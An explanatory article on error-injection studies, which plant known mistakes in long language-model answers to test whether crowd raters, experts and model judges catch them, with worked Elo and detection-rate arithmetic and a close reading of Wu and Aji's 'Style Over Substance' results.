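# Whether human raters notice planted mistakes in long answers: the error-injection studies

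## What is an error-injection study, and why plant mistakes on purpose?

In an error-injection study, researchers put known mistakes into a text and measure whether the people judging it react to them. Researchers now run such studies on the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these answers are long-form, meaning that they run to a paragraph or more, make many separate claims and have no single correct wording. The judges, called raters, are people whom a company or research group pays or recruits to assess answers. Some have expert knowledge, while others are crowd raters, who take the work through an online platform without passing a test of subject knowledge.

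### What raters do with long answers

Developers use raters' judgements to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" to them, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators for Meta's 2023 chat model wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers from variants of the model.

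The reward model gives every answer a number, r. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices, for a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂:

P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This fit uses only the raters' choices. If raters pick an answer containing a false sentence exactly as often as the same answer without it, the fit gives both answers the same score, and this part of the training does not push the model away from the falsehood. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one component of a wider "post-training", in which developers also train models on tasks with answers that a program can verify. He calls the preference stage largely a matter of style. But a program can't verify a paragraph on the causes of a war, so training for that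 kind of writing still relies heavily on human preference.

People also use raters' judgements to compare models. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors vote with one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learn the models' names only afterwards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over 3 million votes. Arena uses the votes to rank models publicly and, according to its *How It Works*, also passes some of the feedback to model developers, so the two uses overlap.

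Arena asks voters which answer is better overall, with no separate question about accuracy. Research teams often do the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", under instructions that stressed overall preference. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that single votes are noisy and that every study of raters therefore has to average over many.

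Long answers are even harder to judge. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, interviewed volunteers who had compared paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Most were computer science graduate students, while the questions covered history, politics and biology. The volunteers often did not know the topic and so could not tell whether an answer was correct, even though they could use Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair and found it especially hard to judge answers that were only partly correct.

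### Why ordinary answers cannot settle the matter

Suppose a rater reads two 300-word answers about gout and votes for the first, which contains one false sentence about diet. The rater may have noticed the false sentence and still thought that answer was better, or may have missed it. Only the vote is recorded, so we can't tell which happened. Since nobody knew in advance that the sentence was false, nobody can count it as a miss, and the vote looks the same as a vote for an accurate answer.

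Hiring specialists to check every claim afterwards is slow and expensive, and the specialists would miss some mistakes too, so errors that both they and the raters overlooked would go uncounted. Checking also wouldn't give a fair comparison, because answers with natural errors, the ones a model makes without being asked to, tend to differ from correct answers in other ways. They may come from a weaker model that also writes worse, or cluster on obscure questions. If raters mark such answers down, the cause might be the false claim or the clumsy prose.

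A planted error removes both difficulties. The researchers know where the mistake is, so they can check every rater's judgment against it, and they also have the original answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a simple version of this design. It compares an original answer with a copy that differs only by one known error, so that differences in style or overall quality don't affect the result. Two such versions are called a minimal pair. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, give a similar reason for planting errors. They tested whether people could find a faulty step in a model's written reasoning under six styles of presentation, and natural errors would have varied from one style to the next.

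### How a study runs, step by step

Researchers begin by choosing questions. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, started with 80 questions in eight categories. They removed mathematics, coding and estimation problems because these require expertise, and role-play and creative writing because judging them depends too much on taste. That left 40 questions they thought the general public could understand. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, chose theirs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 test questions, and skipped politics, religion, superstition and trivia. Filtering questions this way makes raters less likely to miss errors merely because they don't understand the subject. It also means that the results apply to easy, general topics, and raters could perform quite differently on tax law or pharmacology.

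The next step is to get a correct answer to each question. Nahar and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer the questions directly, then checked the answers by hand against relevant sources. The check matters because a rater who spots an unplanted error in the supposedly correct version will seem to be finding fault where there is none.

A language model now usually writes the altered versions on instruction. The number of versions depends on what the study compares. Nahar and colleagues made two for each question, a "minor" one with subtle fabrications and a "major" one with obvious ones. A follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), kept the same three levels (genuine, minor and major) but used three newer models to write the answers, so that one model's habits would not affect all of them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026),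 which tested automatic judges, used five versions, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to an answer with the wrong date, event and colonial power. Wu and Aji made twelve by having GPT-4 write six kinds of answer (correct, one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, spelling mistakes, grammatical mistakes) at about 100 words and again at about 50.

Researchers randomise who sees which version. In a study that uses single ratings, each participant should see a question only once, because someone who had read the clean answer would immediately recognise the spoiled one. Nahar and colleagues solved this with a Latin square, which rotates the versions across participants. Each participant saw 18 questions in random order, six with the genuine answer, six with minor fabrications and six with major ones. Every question appeared in all three versions across the sample, so a difficult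 question could not disadvantage only one version.

When a study shows two answers side by side, some raters tend to prefer the one on the left. Wu and Aji therefore used every pair in both orders. With twelve versions of each answer, this gave 132 ordered pairs per question, or 5,280 comparisons over 40 questions.

The choice of what to ask raters has large consequences. Wu and Aji hired 377 crowd raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them which answer was better or whether the two were tied. They locked the submit button for 20 seconds to stop raters clicking through without reading. Nahar and colleagues kept 419 participants recruited through Prolific, who rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. They put "like", "dislike" and "share" buttons before the accuracy question because asking people about accuracy can change how they engage with a text. Raters who have just been asked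 about accuracy are already looking for mistakes, unlike visitors to Arena.

Finally, the researchers subtract the average result for the version with the mistake from the average for the clean one. Because chance alone decided who saw which version, they can attribute a reliable difference to the alteration. How much they can conclude about the mistake itself depends on whether anything else changed with it.

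### What the studies measure

The simplest measure is the change in rating. If the clean answers average 4.2 out of 5 and those with a planted error average 3.9, the error lowered the average rating by 0.3 points. Ratings are easy to collect, but a drop of that size could mean either that a few raters noticed the mistake and penalized it heavily or that many noticed it and hardly minded.

Where raters choose between two answers, the natural quantity is the win rate: how often the clean version beats the spoiled one. With many versions in play, researchers often condense all the wins and losses into an Elo rating, a score that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If two versions have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of the first against the second is

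Ea = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. After each comparison, a version's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), and Wu and Aji set K at 32. If two versions are both rated 1000 and the first wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16, to 1016, and the other's falls to 984. The final ratings depend a little on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji ran the calculation 10,000 times with the order shuffled.

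Their crowd raters' judgments gave the correct 100-word answers a rating of 1091 and the 100-word answers with several major factual errors a rating of 1025, a gap of 66 points. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−66/400)), or about 0.59, so the correct answer should win about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Since a tie counts as half a win, 59 could also mean 49 wins, 20 ties and 31 losses. The ratings are based on the whole tournament of twelve versions, so a direct tally of games between these two could come out somewhat differently.

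The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings, and a small gap predicts a nearly even split. A gap of 100 points means about 64 wins in 100, one of 200 about 76, and one of 400 about 91. On real leaderboards the gaps at the top are small. In the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code published by LMArena, the company behind Arena, the top model scores 1124 and the tenth 1061. By the same formula, the top model beats the tenth about 59 times in 100. Wu and Aji's crowd preferred a correct answer to one with several major errors by roughly the same margin, but the raters and questions were very different, so the comparison is only a guide to size.

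According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Elo that fits all the votes at once. The reward model in RLHF has the same mathematical form, with r in place of the rating, so multiplying Elo points by ln(10)/400 converts them to the reward scale. A 66-point gap becomes about 0.38, and a reward model that exactly fitted Wu and Aji's crowd would score the two kinds of answer that far apart.

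Ratings and wins show only that raters reacted. To learn whether raters noticed the mistake, researchers ask them to flag errors and calculate the detection rate, which is the share of planted errors that raters flag. This rate can be very misleading on its own. Suppose three raters each read 100 answers, 50 with one planted error and 50 clean. Ann flags everything, Ben tosses a coin, and Cleo reads carefully.

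| Rater | Flags among 50 spoiled answers | Flags among 50 clean answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Cleo | 30 | 5 | 60% | 10% |

Ann catches every error, but only because she flags every text, so her detection rate doesn't show whether she can spot errors. We can see this from her false-alarm rate, the share of error-free texts she flags. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 0 points for Ann, 0 for Ben and 50 for Cleo. A study therefore has to include error-free answers, because without them it can't distinguish Ann from an excellent fact-checker. The proportion of answers with errors matters too. If only 5 answers in 100 contained errors and Cleo kept the same two rates, she would catch 3 of them and flag 9 or 10 of the 95 error-free ones, so about three in four of her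 flags would be mistaken.

To localise an error, a rater must mark where it is, not just report that there is one. Lim and colleagues measured both localisation and false alarms. Their 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, read reasoning traces of about four steps and marked the faulty step, chose "No error", or said they could not tell. Depending on how the trace was laid out, they picked the right step in 52.2% to 95.5% of the traces with planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% to 20.8% of the clean ones. The layout most often named as best for locating errors (by 13 of the 50), which breaks a problem into ordered subproblems, also had the highest false-alarm rate. But each participant judged each layout only once, so there are at most 50 judgements per layout, including both clean traces and those with errors, and the difference between 7.7% and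 20.8% amounts to only a few false alarms.

Someone who guesses at random which of four steps contains the mistake will be right a quarter of the time. In a long answer with thirty claims, a random guess is right about one time in thirty, so a high localisation rate would be hard to reach by luck.

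## How are the mistakes made, and how are they checked?

Researchers can plant a mistake by asking a model to write a new answer that contains one, or by having a model or paid people edit a correct answer. The choice of method largely determines whether anything else in the answer changes too.

### New answers and edited answers

The quickest method is to give a model the question and ask for a wrong answer. Wu and Aji used instructions like this to produce their GPT-4 answers. Prompts can easily introduce other differences between the correct and incorrect versions. For the correct version, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, asks for a paragraph of two to five sentences built on the true answer. For the incorrect version, it supplies a substituted answer and asks for "exactly one fluent English sentence" written as if that answer were true. A judge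 that preferred the correct version might be responding to its accuracy or to its extra sentences.

Matching the prompts would help, but a model that starts from scratch still chooses its own words and details. Suppose the correct answer reads: "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London, after mould contaminated one of his culture plates." Asked for an answer with the wrong year, a model might write: "The Scottish scientist Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1938. It has saved millions of lives since." This version also omits the hospital and the mould, and adds a sentence about saving lives. A rater might prefer the first answer for its story about the mould, without noticing the wrong date in the second.

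Changing 1928 to 1938 in the original sentence produces a minimal pair, two answers that differ only in the year, so only the year can explain a difference in their average ratings. But an editor who changes one date may leave a later sentence that contradicts it, whereas a model that writes a whole answer around 1938 can make the rest of the story fit.

### The EURECOM pipeline

Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, automated the editing. They were testing automatic metrics, which are programs that score an answer's accuracy, rather than human raters. Their pipeline produces five versions of each answer, labeled A0 to A4, each with more errors than the one before. They ran it on 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using reference answers of 250 to 700 characters.

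A language model first paraphrases the reference answer to produce A0, the clean version. Every later version is an edit of A0. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, then marks the phrases in A0 that probably carry facts, such as the objects of verbs, phrases of time and place, and numbers. It skips grammatical subjects, because replacing the subject can disrupt the whole sentence.

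The pipeline next excludes any phrase that shares a meaningful word with the question. For "Why is the sky blue?", it leaves every phrase containing "sky" or "blue" unaltered, since an answer about a green sky would no longer address the question. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a set share, such as the top 80%, as candidates for alteration. It divides these into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important phrases. With eight ranked phrases, one group might get the first and the eighth, and another the second and the seventh.

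A language model then receives A0 with the first group of phrases in square brackets and replaces each with something plausible but wrong. The prompt requires each replacement to be of the same kind, such as a gas for another gas or a country for another country, and not absurd or ungrammatical. The model must list two or three alternatives for each phrase before choosing. The result, A1, is the input for the next round, so A2 contains A1's errors as well as its own. In A4, about a fifth of the marked facts remain unchanged.

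One of the published examples answers the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?" with a short text about Independence Day. The errors build up like this:

| Detail | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the Declaration | July 4, 1776 | August 5, 1776 | August 5, 1781 | August 5, 1781 | August 5, 1781 |
| Congress voted | two days earlier, on July 2 | two days earlier, on July 2 | several days earlier, on July 2 | several days earlier, on August 2 | several days earlier, on August 2 |
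| Status of the day | federal holiday | federal holiday | federal holiday | unofficial event | unofficial event |
| Name of the new country | United States of America | United States of America | United States of America | United States of America | United States of the Colonies |
| Former ruler | British | British | British | British | Spanish |

Only A4 gets the answer to the question wrong. A rater who gives A1 full marks may have missed the date, or may have decided that the date didn't matter because the question was about Britain.

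The A1 error is also easy to find without knowing any history, because the text still calls the holiday the Fourth of July but dates the Declaration to August 5, and it still places a vote on July 2 "two days earlier". A3 repairs part of this contradiction by moving the vote to August 2. The wording also gets worse. "On this day" becomes "On that moment" in A2, and A4 contains the phrase "a proposal of the drafting of Independence". The filter may partly explain that last phrase and "United States of the Colonies", since it protects words from the question and so pushes the model to alter the words around them.

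Gharsallah and colleagues tested the pipeline against human work. An expert wrote versions A0 to A4 by hand for 20 question-answer sets. Two evaluators compared each of these 100 versions with the pipeline's version, without knowing which was which. They picked the one that better matched the intended level of error, accepted both, or rejected both. 85% of the pairs were ties.

That figure is weaker support than it seems. The 20 A0 pairs contain no errors, and 95% of them were ties. On the other 80 pairs, the two evaluators gave the same verdict 41 times, when chance would produce about 36. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.113. The evaluators rejected both versions in 3 of their 160 verdicts. Evaluators who accept nearly everything will produce many ties whether or not the edits are good, and the test included no deliberately botched versions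 to test whether they could recognise one.

The pipeline botched some of the altered answers. In an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", it changed the composer from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still began "Foster composed the song", probably because "Foster" was the subject of that sentence and the parser skips subjects. In an answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, it altered constitutional references and vote counts through all four levels but left the correct answer, the vice president, in place. One of the supposed errors in A1 was that vice presidents had broken ties "approximately 264 times" instead of 264 times, which isn't false. Gharsallah and colleagues discuss both examples as limitations but give no figure for how common such cases are.

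### People as editors

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people insert the errors in *BUMP*, a dataset of 889 minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a short summary of a news article and a copy with one error. The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave them a qualification test, and asked them to change each summary as little as possible when adding the error. One worker turned "homegrown players" into "foreign players" in a summary about football clubs.

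For 693 of the pairs, workers had to introduce a specified one of seven types of error. Six types get the action, the person or thing involved, or the circumstances (time, duration or place) wrong, using a detail either from elsewhere in the article or from outside it. The seventh is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing. For the remaining 196 pairs, workers could introduce any single error.

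*BUMP* gives two reasons for using human editors. First, earlier test sets relied on model-written summaries, which vary in length and style and often contain several errors, so it is hard to tell which error affected a metric's score. Second, Ma and colleagues wanted to find out whether metrics could detect errors that people write. Only the second reason requires people, because the first is an argument for minimal pairs, which a model could also produce by making small, controlled edits. Gharsallah and colleagues say *BUMP* used people because model-made errors had already proved systematically different, but *BUMP* reports that difference as a finding, not as a reason for using people.

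Human editors also make mistakes. In 16% of the edits with an assigned error type, the worker made a different type of error, and Ma and colleagues relabelled those by hand. Some workers in a pilot had simply deleted or added phrases, so the final instructions required the edited summary to be grammatical and plausible, and to carry about as much information as the original. The workers earned 50 cents an edit, so the 889 edits cost roughly $450 in pay, not counting the qualification tests and the manual checking. Longer texts would cost more. OpenAI has had people do a similar job on code, inserting bugs by hand in a procedure it calls tampering.

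Workers who could choose what kind of error to make produced some subtler ones. In a summary about a couple who love the 1960s, a worker told to get a person or thing wrong replaced the name Claire Nugent with Tim Horton. A worker with no assigned error type changed the couple's record player to a black and white TV. Eleven of the twelve metrics scored the Tim Horton version below the original, but only four scored the TV version below it. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how much the instructions to workers can affect the difficulty of the test.

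### Kinds of alteration

Not every planted error replaces one detail with another. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo alter long answers in 22 ways, which gave 2,400 altered answers across writing, reasoning, instruction-following and factual questions. The judges in their study were five language models, not people, but the list of alterations is useful for any study of raters. Six of the types apply to factual answers:

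| Alteration | Example or description | Number of answers | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but wrong fact | electricity becomes magnetism | 94 | little |
| Wrong name | Poland becomes London | 87 | little |
| New false fact | adds a relevant but untrue claim | 68 | longer |
| Wrong number | 1987 becomes 1887 | 74 | none |
| Opposite fact | "will have" becomes "won't have" | 91 | little |
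| Removed fact | deletes a fact critical to the answer | 69 | shorter |

Deletion differs from the other kinds of planted mistake because every sentence left in the answer can still be true. A rater can't find the error by checking claims one at a time and has to know what a complete answer would contain. Raters may also mark the answer down for being shorter.

Doddapaneni and colleagues added 516 harmless alterations that should not change the score, to separate reactions to errors from reactions to any change. Some were failed attempts at planting an error, and the rest were paraphrases by another model. When GPT-4-Turbo judged answers one at a time and explained its scores, its score changed for 46% of the factual errors and 29% of the harmless alterations. The difference, calculated as with the false-alarm rate earlier, is 17 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the harmless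 alterations came from all four kinds of question, but the 46% alone would make GPT-4-Turbo look much better at detecting factual errors than it was.

### Checking by hand

A manipulation check tests whether the altered answer contains the intended change and whether anything else changed too. Usually people do this by reading the answers. Doddapaneni and colleagues had graduate students compare all the altered answers that GPT-4-Turbo produced with the originals and sort them into valid, invalid and harmless. They found that the model sometimes strayed from its instructions, and sometimes explained an error but never put it in the text. If an answer without the error reached raters, those who correctly found none would be counted as having missed one.

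Researchers who check only a sample of the planted errors can estimate how much invalid ones distort the results. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewing systems. A second model used a checklist to remove edits that weren't errors and edits that a reader would take for a typo, such as a changed value that the paper never uses again. The team then audited 40 of the remaining edits by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. A perfect reviewer who flagged only real errors would therefore score between 82.5% and 95% on those 40. The best system in the study caught 71.6% of the planted errors across a larger set, so part of its shortfall from a perfect score is due to flaws in the test.

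In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked their planted errors particularly thoroughly for a study with human participants. They took a model's step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and altered each by removing a key step, negating a claim or inventing a detail. The pipeline redid an edit if a checking model found the intended error missing or an unintended one present. Two annotators then reviewed 120 of the altered explanations. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%, and judged 97.5% to be coherent.

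The checking model was much less reliable for omissions. Given definitions of the three error types, it recognised 98% of the negated claims and 99% of the inventions but only 79% of the omissions, and it wrongly reported errors in 20% of the clean explanations. When told to look for missing premises, it found 90% of the omissions, but its false alarm rate rose to 50%. Researchers who plant omissions therefore can't leave the checking to a model, at least with prompts like these.

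### Checking by machine

A cheaper check uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a replaced fact, researchers give the model the original first and the altered answer second. If the original gives 1928, "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" contradicts it, so the edit passes.

The contradiction test works best for replaced facts. Even a properly made deletion would fail it, because a shortened answer still follows from the full one. To detect deletions, researchers have to swap the two texts and confirm that the full answer doesn't follow from the short one. An added falsehood often neither follows from the original nor contradicts it, because the original doesn't mention the matter.

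Park and colleagues included an entailment model in a set of automatic scores for written reasoning. One score measures whether steps are missing and another whether the text contradicts itself. Their omissions worsened the missing-step score by 2.38 standard deviations and the self-contradiction score by only 0.03. The negated claims worsened the self-contradiction score by 1.04 and the missing-step score by 1.24, so the scores did not identify them specifically as contradictions. Park and colleagues argue that negating a key step inevitably disturbs the structure of the reasoning too. That is reasonable, but it means the automatic scores alone can't show that only one thing changed. The scores could not check the invented details, because many of those details concerned the picture and the scores use only text.

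Researchers can also train a classifier, called a discriminator, on some of the pairs to tell altered answers from originals, then test it on the rest. If it can sort the unseen pairs without using factual knowledge, the editing has left some trace in the wording, which raters might also notice. Researchers would hope for an accuracy close to 50%. A high score is harder to interpret when the classifier is a large language model, because it may be detecting the factual errors themselves.

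Edits may not be clean even if a discriminator finds nothing. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially altered summaries to spot contradictions with the source. When Ma and colleagues ran it on *BUMP*, it scored the spoiled summary below the original in 59.5% of the typed pairs and 48.0% of the freestyle ones, while guessing would give about 50%. It did much better on a set of model-written summaries. It had probably learned to detect one kind of error and missed others, so a discriminator used as a manipulation check needs training on edits from the same source as the ones it has to check.

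### What a good check must rule out

Planting a mistake can also change an answer's tone. In the Independence Day example, "two days earlier" became "several days earlier" and a federal holiday became an "unofficial event", which made the text vaguer as well as less accurate. Raters who dislike vague answers could mark it down without noticing the errors. Park and colleagues varied confidence separately from the errors, and counted words such as "perhaps" and "clearly" in each version to confirm that the confidence had changed as intended. Counting these words in an original and its altered copy would show whether a planted error had made the answer sound more or less certain.

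Length is simpler to check. Park and colleagues found a mean difference of only 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) between their confident, neutral and hedged versions. Deleting a fact shortens the answer, so deletions can't pass this check. One remedy is a third version that instead leaves out an unimportant sentence of similar length. If ratings fall equally for both cuts, the raters are probably responding to length rather than to the missing fact.

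The remaining problem is that a planted error may be so absurd that anyone would catch it. If a study used many such errors, its detection rate would be high but would tell us little about whether raters notice a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph. The EURECOM prompt forbids absurd replacements, but that instruction may not always be followed, and an error can also be obvious because it contradicts the next sentence. Researchers can test for both by showing the altered answer to a few people who know nothing about the subject and asking them to mark the sentence that seems wrong. If they choose the planted error far more often than chance, raters in the main study won't need to know any facts to find it.

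## Do raters choosing between two answers mark down planted mistakes?

The best-known evidence that raters reward style over substance comes from Wu and Aji. They write in their abstract that answers with factual errors scored higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Their scores only partly support this for the crowd raters, and mostly contradict it for a second group, whom they call experts.

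### Twelve answers to one question

GPT-4 wrote each version separately. For the factual errors, it could make up names, get numbers or facts wrong, or give bad suggestions, and it had to list every error with a justification. The prompts for "several minor" and "several major" errors differ by one word. For the language errors, GPT-4 had to write like someone learning English, with two or three small mistakes for an advanced learner and five or more serious ones for an intermediate learner. GPT-4 sometimes left the errors out, so Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited them where necessary.

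One of the questions asked for the most effective ways to deal with stress. The published examples run to about 50 words each:

| Version | What the answer recommends |
|---|---|
| Correct | exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, meditation, and support from friends, family or a professional |
| Minor factual errors | tennis, yoga or a marathon, ten hours of sleep, three full meals, no caffeine, and meditation with "a professional like John Zen" |
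| Major factual errors | ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, Dr. Monty Farquhar's seminars, and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga |
| Spelling mistakes | deep breaths, exercise, a balanced diet and a hobby, with words such as "Whenevr" and "overral" |
| Grammatical mistakes | exercise, meditation, sleep, healthy food, talking to others, and no caffeine, alcohol or nicotine, in broken sentences |

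Raters don't need special knowledge to reject the coffee or the Floga. The minor errors are much harder to penalise. A rater can't tell whether John Zen exists, and running a marathon is odd advice rather than a false statement. Some raters may have preferred the version with minor errors because it is more specific than the correct one.

The language versions also did not fully follow their instructions. The "advanced" learner's answer contains at least eight mistakes, several of them grammatical, although the prompt asked for two or three. The five answers also give different advice, so they are not minimal pairs.

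### What the two groups preferred

The crowd raters judged all 5,280 comparisons. They were experienced platform workers from the United States, each with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. The 20 experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, ten each, under the same instructions. Each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so "expert" here means well educated and fluent in English, not necessarily knowledgeable about the subject of the question. The experts took about two minutes per comparison.

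The Elo ratings came out as follows:

| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
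| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Both groups put the correct 100-word answer first. The next table converts the gaps into expected win rates for that answer against five others:

| Opponent of the correct 100-word answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
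| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct answer at 50 words | 67% | 68% |

Experts and crowd raters reacted almost identically to grammar and length, and both gave little weight to a single minor error. They differed on answers with several errors, especially major ones, which the experts marked down heavily and the crowd only slightly.

Careless clicking alone cannot explain the crowd's results. If some crowd raters judged as the experts did and the rest chose at random, nearly three-quarters would have to be choosing at random to bring the experts' 83% down to the crowd's 59%. But that mixture would also cut the preference for the longer correct answer from 68% to about 55%, and the crowd's actual figure is 67%. Most of these raters were responding to something in the answers, possibly length, which they could compare without reading either answer.

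### Does the headline hold?

Crowd raters did prefer answers with factual errors to short answers. Even the 100-word answers with several major errors (1025) scored above the correct 50-word ones (970), a gap that predicts they would win about 58 of 100 comparisons. They scored only ten points above answers with grammatical mistakes (1015), which is close to an even split. Answers with spelling mistakes (1041) scored above those with several factual errors, minor or major, so the headline claim does not extend to spelling.

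The experts reversed the order. They rated the 100-word answers with major errors 892, below both the short correct answers (1029) and the ungrammatical ones (1108). By their ratings, the short correct answer should beat the long one with major errors 69% of the time, and the ungrammatical answer should beat it 78% of the time. Long answers with several minor errors rated level with the short correct ones. The experts' ratings fit the headline only for answers with a single minor error, which they rated 1137 and so marked down less than short or ungrammatical answers.

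Wu and Aji also used two models as judges, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1, and the models' results fall between those of the two human groups. Both models scored short correct answers above long ones with major errors (1096 to 861 for GPT-4, 1052 to 979 for Claude-1). They also scored answers with major factual errors above answers with grammatical errors, GPT-4 by 90 points and Claude-1 by 75. Of the four sets of judges, only the crowd preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones.

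GPT-4 had to explain its verdicts, and its explanations show that it sometimes detected the major errors and still chose the answer containing them over the short correct one. Crowd raters may have done the same, but they gave no reasons.

The crowd penalised bad language and bad facts about equally, so "style over substance" doesn't describe its choices very well either. Grammatical mistakes lowered a 100-word answer's rating by 76 points, and major factual errors lowered it by 66. Halving the length lowered it by 121. Every 100-word version scored above every 50-word version, whatever mistakes it contained. The lowest-rated long answer scored 1015 and the highest-rated short one 1002.

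Whether that preference is a fault depends on what the raters thought they were judging. An answer with twice as many words can cover more of the question, and Wu and Aji acknowledge that the instructions listed level of detail among the criteria. They still call the preference "arguably undesirable", because it can rank a flawed long answer above a sound short one. The crowd's ratings do show this happening, but they don't show that elegant prose swayed the raters.

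The paper's text and its Elo table disagree about length bias. The text describes the experts as the least biased towards long answers, based on how individual choices split by word count. In the table, the experts' six long versions average 154 points above their six short ones, while the crowd's long versions average only 92 above. If the expert sample was balanced, only about 109 of its 200 comparisons set a long answer against a short one, so the 154 could easily be off by 30 points or more. The ratings give no reason to think that the experts cared less about length than the crowd did, but major errors outweighed length for the experts and not for the crowd.

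### How much of this could be chance?

Each comparison involves two versions, so the crowd judged each of the twelve versions about 880 times over 5,280 comparisons, and the experts judged each about 33 times over 200.

A win rate measured over n comparisons has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of roughly 0.5/√n. That is 1.7 percentage points for 880 comparisons and 8.7 for 33. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so each crowd rating has a standard error of about 12 Elo points and each expert rating about 60. The standard error of the difference between two ratings is √2 times as large, or about 17 points for the crowd and 85 for the experts.

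| Gap, in Elo points | Size | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: correct over major errors | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Crowd: major errors over short correct | 55 | 17 | 3.2 |
| Crowd: major errors over grammatical mistakes | 10 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Experts: correct over major errors | 270 | 85 | 3.2 |
| Experts: grammatical mistakes over major errors | 216 | 85 | 2.5 |
| Experts: short correct over major errors | 137 | 85 | 1.6 |

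A gap more than twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the crowd marked down major errors but still preferred long answers containing them to short correct ones. For major errors, the headline's claim about grammar rests on a ten-point gap that could easily be zero. The experts clearly penalised major errors too, but they only probably preferred the short correct answer to the long one with major errors.

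These figures are rough. Ties reduce the chance variation a little, but reusing the same 40 questions and raters adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. A different set of 40 questions might move the ratings by more than 12 points.

Wu and Aji justify the size of the expert sample by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player, and that each version was in at least 28 comparisons. That may be enough to tell a club player from a master, who are hundreds of points apart, but many of the gaps in this study are under 50 points. Twelve versions make 66 possible pairs, so the experts' 200 comparisons include each pair only about three times, while the crowd compared each pair 80 times. The experts' ranking of major errors against short correct answers therefore comes mostly from how both did against other versions.

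The small number of games may also make the experts' gaps look smaller than they are. Ratings start at 1000 and move by at most 32 points a game, so after 33 games some have probably not moved as far as they would with more. Wu and Aji shuffled the order of the games, but this doesn't make up for having so few. *LLMEval*, which compared ways of ranking language models, also found Elo ratings unstable for this purpose.

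### Ties and disagreement

Human raters chose ties more often than the two model judges did, and experts chose them more often than crowd raters did. Ties bring the ratings closer together.

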